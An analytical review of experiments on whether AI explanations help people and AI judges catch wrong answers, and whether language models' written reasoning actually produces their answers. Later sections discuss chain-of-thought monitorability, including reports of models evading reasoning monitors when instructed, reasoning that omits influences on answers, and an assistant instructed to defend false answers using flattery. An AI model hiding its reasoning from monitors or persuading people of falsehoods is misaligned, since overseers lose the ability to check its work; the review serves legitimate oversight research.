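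This result comes from an exploratory analysis and is weaker than the paper implies. The paper reports P < 0.001 for the interaction between explanations and accuracy, but its test statistic, F(1, 216) = 7.40, corresponds to about 0.007. The result is still evidence that people don't always use an explanation that could reveal an error. Low stakes could explain this under the cost-benefit account, since the applicants were fictitious, but if low stakes can explain every failure to check, the account is hard to disprove. A fair test has to set the effort and the reward in advance, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did, preferably on tasks that are harder to verify than a maze.

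For many important decisions, nobody can verify the answer in time. A loan officer can't check today whether an applicant will repay in five years, however good the explanation. At most, the explanation can reveal that the AI has its facts wrong, which can still be valuable. In the meal experiment, photographs of similar meals showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

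## Experiments with people judging language models' answers

Language models give reasons with almost every answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. People often ask about things they don't know, which makes the reasons hard for them to check. Many chatbot users are therefore more like the beginner at chess than like someone tracing a marked route through a maze.

### Length, sources and contradictions

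In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and his colleagues measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, which is roughly the probability it assigns to an answer. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, according to UC Irvine's announcement of the study (2025). Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

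Steyvers and his colleagues then adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. The internal confidence must therefore have contained information about likely errors that the ordinary explanations left out. An explanation's length gives little indication of whether the answer is wrong, since a model can write three paragraphs defending a wrong answer about as easily as a right one.

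*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance as well as confidence. The researchers gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI system. Half the answers were wrong, but participants didn't know how many. Some answers came alone, and others came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, including the wrong ones.

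The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI. The values of d' and c are calculated from the published percentages.

| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

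The first d' is negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. On such questions the wrong answer tends to look more plausible than the right one.

The explanation mainly lowered c, as a persuasive display would. It also raised d' slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. On a seven-point scale, people rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 and the justification for wrong answers at 5.51. They wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation or links, but only 28% when they saw an explanation. Follow-up questions are one of the few ways an overseer can uncover an error, so explanations may make errors harder to catch in a way that acceptance rates don't measure.

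Links to sources were more useful. They led people to follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (P = 0.002). Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click and about 20% when there were no links. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

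The links in this experiment were real and relevant, but their mere presence also seemed to reassure people. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 with links. Irrelevant links might therefore reassure people without correcting them, although Kim and colleagues did not test any.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People followed 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones (P = 0.002). So they noticed some of the contradictions, but they still followed these answers about as often as wrong answers with no explanation (73%). The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the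 three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Reasoning traces on hard exam problems

The explanations in that experiment were short paragraphs supporting an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared such explanations with a model's full reasoning trace on problems that most participants couldn't solve. They recruited 125 high school graduates and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full trace is available to users, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants earned an extra 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

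The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only R1's answers. A second also saw R1's trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw an explanation of why the answer was correct, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations and arguments after R1 had answered.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
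|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The acceptance rates are from the paper, and each is based on about 100 judgments. The values of d' and c were calculated for this report by applying the standard formulas to those rates.

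Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept more answers, right or wrong. Their figures for the trace don't fit this description. People who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. If the trace had lowered c to −0.39 without changing d', they would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. The trace seems to have made people both more willing to accept answers and better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The claim fits the one-sided explanation somewhat better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4 points, though acceptance of right answers rose by 14.

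The paper also reports false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer, and between 40.9% and 43.9% for the groups that saw explanations. By this measure, every kind of explanation helped. Palod and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the answer-only group to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. That is reasonable, but it implies that the explanations gave people some basis for judging the answers.

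All of these differences are uncertain. d' is 0.42 higher with the trace than with the answer alone, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. c is 0.20 lower, with an interval from about 0.46 lower to 0.05 higher. Both intervals treat the judgments as independent, but each person judged eight problems, four of which were the same for everyone, so the true uncertainty is greater. The experiment therefore can't establish whether traces inform people.

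The same goes for the claim that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their d' of 0.54 is practically the same as the trace's 0.57, and people in both groups judged correctly 60.4% of the time. The main difference is that the arguments left c almost unchanged. An overseer who considers accepting a wrong answer much worse than rejecting a right one would still prefer the arguments, because people who saw them accepted 47% of the wrong answers, compared with 54% for people who saw the trace.

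A trace could be informative because it shows a model's false starts and doubts, which a polished explanation omits. The ratings of the traces are weak evidence for this. People accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they had found helpful and 36% of the others. The published percentages imply that about 55% of the answers with helpful traces were right, compared with 44% of the others. This difference in accuracy is small, and people rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

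Accuracy also varied with people's own knowledge. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, 47% of judgments were correct with the answer alone and 59% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 80% and 64%. An explanation may distract people who could have relied on what they knew, although these subgroups are small and the second result could easily be chance.

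After each judgment, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. Yet V3 wrote the one-sided explanations without seeing how R1 had reached its answer. It was given only the problem and the answer, and was told to explain why the answer was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness applies almost exactly here.

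### Persuasive wording and confident tone

Some experiments vary how an explanation sounds. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw its explanation, which the researchers had told it to write neutrally, somewhat persuasively or extremely persuasively. The explanations increased reliance without improving accuracy.

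Only the neutral explanation clearly increased how often people followed the prediction, compared with the prediction alone (P = 0.03). Reliance was lower again with the extremely persuasive version, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. That version also made people take longer to decide. 49 of 160 people were more accurate than the AI with the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with 37 of 160 with the two persuasive versions. This difference could be due to chance.

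It seems that asking a model to be as persuasive as possible doesn't necessarily make its explanations more effective. The result is weaker evidence about models whose training has selected for text that readers accept, because such text may not sound like a sales pitch.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the tone and correctness of an AI model's reasoning separately. Each of 800 people saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and the model's verdict on whether someone's behavior was morally acceptable. The model's reasoning was either sound or contained one planted flaw (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). The researchers also changed words such as "might" and "definitely" to make the reasoning sound hedged, neutral or confident. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the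 verdict and their trust in the system.

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust fell by about a point for contradictions and invented details, and it fell significantly even for missing steps, so the averages don't support Park and colleagues' description of their participants as trusting the model regardless of flaws in its reasoning. Trust stayed high mainly when people missed the flaw. Participants who failed to notice a flaw gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning, while those who noticed one gave 1.99. Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, and also the most common when the researchers examined the unedited reasoning of six models.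 They were probably easier to notice in the experiment than in ordinary use, because the first question people answered was whether the reasoning contained an error.

Confident wording reduced the share of people who reported an error to 40.5%, from 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording. Agreement and trust barely changed. Park and colleagues interpret the drop as less scrutiny, but these averages appear to include cases with sound reasoning, since people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed cases overall, which is higher than all three averages. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, with people less ready to report any error but no worse at seeing real ones. The drop was largest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording also left at least some real errors unreported.

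### Less trust without less reliance

A display can also lower trust. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in scientific papers. It marks claims the papers don't support and shows what the answer left out. The researchers compared it with a more conventional interface, in which users clicked a sentence to see the passage it came from.

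Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used both interfaces to revise a language model's drafts about Mars exploration. Their trust in the model averaged 4.22 out of 7 after using the conventional interface and 3.68 after using PaperTrail (P = 0.015). The team measured reliance by how much of the draft participants kept, with 1 meaning that they had changed nothing. Reliance averaged 0.73 with the conventional interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.31).

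Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust was not enough to change behavior, and suggest that participants kept the model's text to avoid a mentally demanding job. This is plausible and resembles the result for the faulty household robot, which people rated as less trustworthy but obeyed about as often. But the measure of reliance is coarse. A participant who corrected three wrong numbers in a 300-word draft would score almost 1, about the same as one who corrected nothing. The researchers also excluded people who rushed through the tasks without using the interface, some of whom may have been the most reliant. With 26 people and widely varying scores, the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

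The study also doesn't show whether the lower trust was deserved, because the researchers didn't score whether participants found the errors in the drafts. Participants rated PaperTrail as less usable (4.48 compared with 5.05, P = 0.026), and irritation with the interface may have affected their ratings of the model, even though those questions were only about the model.

### Assistants that are always wrong

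In most of these experiments, people never learned which answers were right. Someone who uses the same assistant every day might learn how reliable it is and discount its arguments accordingly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make false statements.

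In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many participants adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Form of advice | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
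|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | Conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right | Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and right | Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Participant confident and right | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Participant confident and right | One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

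People who got feedback relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The first two rows come from separate experiments run at different times, but the third experiment assigned feedback at random among 420 students, and the pattern was the same.

Even without feedback, people had some idea that the assistant was unreliable. Unsure participants rated how often it had said something incorrect, giving the assistant that was always wrong 4.0 out of 7 and the one that was always right 3.0, a significant difference. But this suspicion didn't affect whether they followed it in the last conversation.

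Feedback corrected people's general readiness to accept advice but didn't help them judge each argument. In the third experiment, participants first answered the fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. After four conversations with an assistant that had always been correct, two thirds of them switched to a wrong answer. In signal detection terms, the assistant's record shifts c, the threshold for accepting its advice. Such deference is sensible when an assistant's record is a fair guide to its next answer, but in this experiment the record was deliberately misleading. Still, a good record doesn't protect people from an assistant's rare errors, and it may make them more likely to accept those errors.

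Trust was also high before the model had any track record. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, 83% of participants who disagreed with the model in the first conversation adopted its answer. Four correct answers did not significantly increase that rate. Mistakes had a larger effect. Participants followed the assistant in 90% of final conversations if it had always been right, but in only 55% if it had been right half the time.

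The fourth experiment also recruited people as advisors. Across all the conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. A perfect record helped the AI but made no clear difference for the human advisors (51% compared with 45%). Jones and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a subject explain even a right answer badly, so they get less credit for it. The AI's messages were also about four times as long, which may have raised confidence, as length did in Steyvers's experiments.

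As with the reasoning traces, the assistant's arguments seem to have both persuaded participants and given them some information about whether it was right. In the third experiment, participants without feedback adopted the assistant's answer in 81% of the early conversations in which it disagreed with them and was right, and in 48% of those in which it was wrong. With the one-line hints, which gave no reasons, they did so in 25% of cases when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Conversations therefore made participants much more willing to change their answers than hints did, and better at telling when they should. For conversations, c is about −0.41 and d' about 0.93; for hints, c is about 0.57 and d' about −0.21.

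How much an AI's argument informs people depends on what they already know. Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments and estimated that an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident in their answer, but about 17 points with people who were 90% confident. Most of this advantage came from people who were confident and right, because they became harder to talk out of their answer. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the other evidence that explanations protect people least on questions they know little about.

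The researchers also looked for tactics associated with success. When the assistant's first message included flattery, the odds of persuading the participant were 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for how the participant opened the conversation. They didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

The assistant sometimes admitted that its assigned answer was wrong. This was a useful warning, because it happened in 8% of the conversations in which an AI had to defend a wrong answer and in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a right one. On the questions that the researchers kept for the fourth experiment, GPT-4.5 had made this admission in 4.6% of its attempts to defend a wrong answer, but the newer GPT-5 never made it in 702 conversations.

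## Whether a language model's written reasoning produces its answers

People tended to accept more of DeepSeek R1's right answers when they could read its reasoning trace. The model may also need the trace to get the answer right. Researchers can test this by ablation, as they can with the parts of a robot, but here they remove, damage or replace text in the trace.

If accuracy then falls, the text contributes to the answer, but not necessarily in the way a reader would assume. A line of arithmetic might help because the reasoning is sound, because it stores a number for later, or merely because writing it lets the model do more computation.

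### Readable traces and useful traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared the reasoning traces that help a model with those that people find clear. They trained four small models to answer questions about overlapping events, such as which other employer a man had while he worked at a certain university. Every training example contained a trace followed by the right answer. The trace was either R1's raw trace, a summary of it, an explanation based on it, or a short correct trace that a program generated by picking out the relevant fact. 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, rated five examples.

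| Trace | Accuracy of models trained on it | "Helped me understand" (1–5) | Mental demand (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 trace | Highest in three of four models | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary | Usually in between | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | Usually in between | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Program's correct trace | Lowest | 4.86 | 2.31 |

Across all the questions about clarity, R1's traces averaged about 3.4. The traces that people liked best helped the models least.

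This doesn't show that being hard to read makes a trace useful. R1's traces were also much longer than the others and came from a far stronger model, so they may have contained useful material that readers found tedious. The summaries come closest to a readable version of the same content, but at no more than 100 words they had to omit most of it. The experiment also used a single set of questions, and no rater saw more than one kind of trace.

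### Traces from the wrong problem

A better-controlled experiment keeps the form of the trace but breaks its connection to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The correct traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm, which listed the squares it considered and their estimated costs. They trained other models with the logs swapped, so that each maze came with a different maze's log but its own correct path.

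On new mazes of the kind used in training, models trained without traces found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct traces and 83.3% for models trained on swapped traces. None of the traces written by the models trained on swapped traces was valid. With a second type of maze, the gap was larger, with models trained on correct traces finding a valid path 56.2% of the time and those trained on swapped traces 89.1%.

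Reinforcement learning then widened the gap between accuracy and validity. On the second type of maze, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Having a trace therefore mattered a great deal in these mazes, but it did not matter whether the trace made sense as a record of a search. The result is striking, but it comes from models with about 380 million parameters trained only on mazes.

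The evidence from ordinary language is less clear. In a fuller paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati trained models on short correct traces, short traces that were deliberately wrong, or answers alone, and found that no kind of training was best on every dataset. On the questions about overlapping events, one model scored 63.9% after training on wrong traces, 52.9% after correct ones and 60.3% after answers alone. On questions people had typed into the search engine Bing, the same model scored 20.3% after wrong traces, 26.3% after correct ones and 3.4% after answers alone.

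The paper also reports that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. This figure apparently counts the problems where both the trace and the answer were right, so it is low partly because the models often got the answer wrong. One model trained on correct traces answered only 40% of the questions about overlapping events correctly, so its figure could not have been above 40%. Bhambri and colleagues also found no significant association between correct traces and correct answers, but they tested only models trained on wrong traces, where there was little reason to expect one.

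A larger problem is that models trained on answers alone usually did about as well as the others on two of the three datasets. If a model can answer questions without reasoning, its performance on them provides little evidence about whether the content of its reasoning matters.

### Longer problems need the right content

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used grade-school mathematics problems whose length the researchers could control. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, and asks for one of them. A program can check every step of a solution. The researchers trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on similar problems and longer ones.

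| Trace used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Models with no trace did better than the 81.7% overall score for swapped traces, so this result does not repeat the maze result. The swapped-trace average is high because most of the short problems can be solved without written steps. At 15 operations, the swapped-trace model was right only 19.9% of the time, not far above the 15% it would score by always answering zero. Irrelevant steps were therefore useless on problems that needed written steps.

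The jumbled traces, by contrast, show that text can help a model answer correctly even when a reader can't follow it. The researchers shuffled the words and numbers in the first sentences of each trace into a meaningless block, which the models learned to imitate. None of the traces these models wrote passed the program's checks. Yet on problems with 15 operations, the model with 30% of sentences jumbled answered correctly three times as often as the model with no trace, presumably because the names and numbers it needed were still there.

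Training on correct traces didn't guarantee valid ones either. On problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of the model's correct answers came with an invalid trace, but with 23 operations the share was 31.6%. In about half of those invalid traces, the arithmetic was correct and the only error was using a quantity that the problem didn't call for. If two quantities both equal 21, for example, using the wrong one still gives the right answer. A reader would have to compare each step with the problem to notice the error.

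### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Tests of faithfulness change the question instead of the reasoning trace. In a common version, researchers add a hint that points to one option in a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) summarizes two of the best-known results. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models justified biased answers without acknowledging the bias. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when models trained to reason at length used a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

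Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind responded in 2025 that these failures came from questions the models could answer without written reasoning. They considered the written reasoning in such cases a justification for an answer the model had already computed internally, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). Emmons and colleagues argued that if a model can't reach the answer without writing out its steps, a reader should be able to find the important reasoning in the text.

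### Why hard problems push reasoning into the text

The argument depends on the fact that most language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers to predict the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Results can move up to higher layers and across to later tokens, but a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of steps must pass through the text.

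Suppose a network has 10 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation. A calculation with 35 steps that each depend on the one before then needs at least four passes through the network, so the model has to write down intermediate results at least three times. The network can do many steps side by side in a single pass if they don't depend on each other.

This could explain why swapped traces helped with mazes but not with long mathematics problems. A trace from another problem gives the network more passes, and so more room for parallel work, but it carries no intermediate results from one pass to the next. The model can record those results in the answer to a maze as it writes, because that answer is a long list of moves, but the answer to a mathematics problem is one number, which is too short to hold them. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

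Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can perform between one readable point and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper limits of 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. A 27-fold increase in size thus raised the limit only 2.6-fold. The limit for the largest model is

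11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 operations, so a transformer can't get around the limit by silently working for longer.

A model with a different design could do long reasoning without writing it down. A recurrent network passes internal results directly from one token to the next, so the limit on its unwritten reasoning grows in proportion to the length of the text. The same is true of some proposed systems that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, unless people find a way to read the numbers.

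The argument shows that some of the reasoning must be in the text, but not that people will understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words in roughly their normal sense because the models learned from human writing. The jumbled traces in the mathematics study are an exception that researchers created on purpose. Training could also weaken this tendency, for example by rewarding shorter reasoning or penalizing certain content.

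### Evidence from easy and hard questions

Several experiments support the main prediction, that written reasoning matters more on harder problems. In tests by Emmons and colleagues, models needed written reasoning to do the task. According to Bürger and colleagues, monitors that read this reasoning detected their targets every time or nearly every time.

Jia and Mu took problems that a model had solved, put an error into one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model followed the error to a wrong answer, the text had affected the result. One model from Google's Gemma family did this in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge exam questions and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The type of error explained little of the difference between tasks. Errors in numbers led to a wrong answer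 in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task, while misleading statements did so in 6.5% on grade-school mathematics.

The increase may exaggerate how much more the text matters on hard tasks, because errors there are also harder to notice and repair. When a model recovers from an error, it may have ignored its written reasoning or worked out the step again in the new text. Jia and Mu couldn't reliably separate these two cases. The share of recoveries that their AI judge classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions.

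In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with the models' internal activity. They trained a probe, a small network that predicts a model's final answer from that activity, and had another AI model look for the answer in the text written so far. On exam questions that mostly required recall, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the model reading the text improved at more similar rates.

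The researchers measured the mismatch as the difference in how the two accuracies rose as the text grew. R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so a fair amount of its reasoning on the harder science questions may still have been for show. Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy.

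A single trace can also contain both kinds of text. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces off after each sentence and asked three models for an answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at one sentence, around the middle of the trace on average, and later text hardly changed it. In one model the jump came after 13% to 23% of the text, and in another after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues think differences between model families matter more here than the difficulty of the question, whereas *Reasoning Theater* emphasizes difficulty.

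They then altered numbers in one model's traces on competition mathematics. The final answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. Much of the later text consisted of the model apparently doubting and rechecking its answer, which might reassure readers but rarely affected the result.

Rechecking may still be useful, since a check that finds no error also leaves the answer unchanged. The researchers located each jump by looking back from the final answer, so if a recheck had changed the answer, they would probably have placed the jump later. Stopping early is a fairer test, because the probe that determines when to stop has no access to the rest of the trace. Stopping early shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that late rechecks seldom correct a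 wrong answer.

### Necessary reasoning can still be incomplete

Even if a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the written reasoning may omit something that shaped the answer. Bürger and colleagues tested this on the difficult task of diagnosing thyroid disease. They considered written reasoning necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it.

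To see how much one fact about a patient mattered, they compared the model's answers with and without that fact. If the model gives the correct diagnosis in a share *a* of its responses with the fact and a share *b* without it, then the fact influenced at least this share of the correct responses:

R = (a − b) / a

For example, if a model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time without it, sex influenced at least 20% of its correct diagnoses. Sex should appear in the reasoning for at least that share of them.

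In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that needed written reasoning, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%. There was almost never any mention in the reasoning that either had mattered. A model might need written reasoning for only part of a diagnosis. For example, it might need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's sex into account in a single pass, without writing anything about it.

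Sex can be a legitimate consideration in a diagnosis, and leaving it out of the written reasoning isn't evidence of concealment. But an overseer checking for improper bias would find the same omission. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the text will reliably reveal a factor only if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it. A complicated plan to deceive someone may need that many steps, but a simple prejudice probably doesn't.

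### How the newest models change the picture

How much reasoning has to be written down depends on the model as well as the problem. When Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with smaller models trained to imitate it, the largest model's answers were predictable earliest. A large model may simply recall an answer that a small model has to work out in writing.

This matters more now that leading models can do more without written reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what three developers had published by October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and that the new model can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind said that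 Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. Most of these assessments rely on the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

OpenAI found in adversarial tests that models of Astra's class, when researchers told them to, could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The argument about hard problems predicts this, but the range of tasks that need little reasoning is growing.

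A change in design may be part of the reason. According to press reports, Astra uses a looped transformer, which can send information through some of its layers repeatedly before writing the next token. OpenAI hasn't definitively confirmed this. If the reports are right, Astra can carry out more steps in sequence between tokens, so fewer problems require it to write out its reasoning.

The change has been slower among models whose weights are public. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of consecutive computation these models can do without writing anything down has grown slowly in recent years, mostly in line with their number of layers. The paper's measure depends mainly on a model's design and ignores most later training, so it would miss a model that had learned to use the same depth more efficiently.

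An overseer can test how much a particular model relies on written reasoning by measuring its accuracy on similar problems when it has to answer immediately. If accuracy falls sharply, the answers depend on much of the reasoning, at least up to the point where the answer stops changing, and errors in that part deserve attention. If accuracy barely changes, the reasoning contributes little to the answers, however careful it looks, and the overseer should check them some other way. In either case, the reasoning may omit some of what influenced the answer.

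## Experiments with AI models as judges

A person who is misled by a convincing explanation usually accepts one wrong answer. An AI judge with the same weakness can do more harm, because developers also use its grades as a reward in training.

### The same answer with different explanations

Cai and colleagues kept the image, question and answer the same and varied only the explanation. They used 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, got 84 of the answers right and 96 wrong, and wrote the explanations. Fourteen AI judges rated each answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The judges saw the image but no answer key.

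Each explanation that supported the answer was a plain justification written afterwards, the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had written along with the answer, or a version of that reasoning rewritten to be persuasive. For example, one chart question asked which country ended with the second-lowest income per person. The plain justification for "Ethiopia" was that Pakistan's line finished lowest and Ethiopia's just above it. The researchers also tried generic text that would fit any question, and reasoning taken from a different question. The table gives averages across the 14 judges.

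| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in d' | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | +0.04 | −0.39 |
| Written reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | +0.09 | −0.45 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | +0.06 | −0.39 |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Reasoning for another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.05 | +0.95 |

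With supporting explanations, the judges rejected right answers about 11 percentage points less often and wrong answers about 13 points less often. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to about 56.5%. In signal detection terms, the judges became more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong (d'). However, the data don't exclude a useful improvement in d', which was only about 0.5 without explanations. For the plain justification, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d' runs from −0.16 to +0.26.

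When AI judges had called an answer definitely incorrect, they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time once it came with a supporting explanation. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because the order of the options varied and some judges' output is partly random, but judges accepted these answers only 10% of the time when they came with generic text instead.

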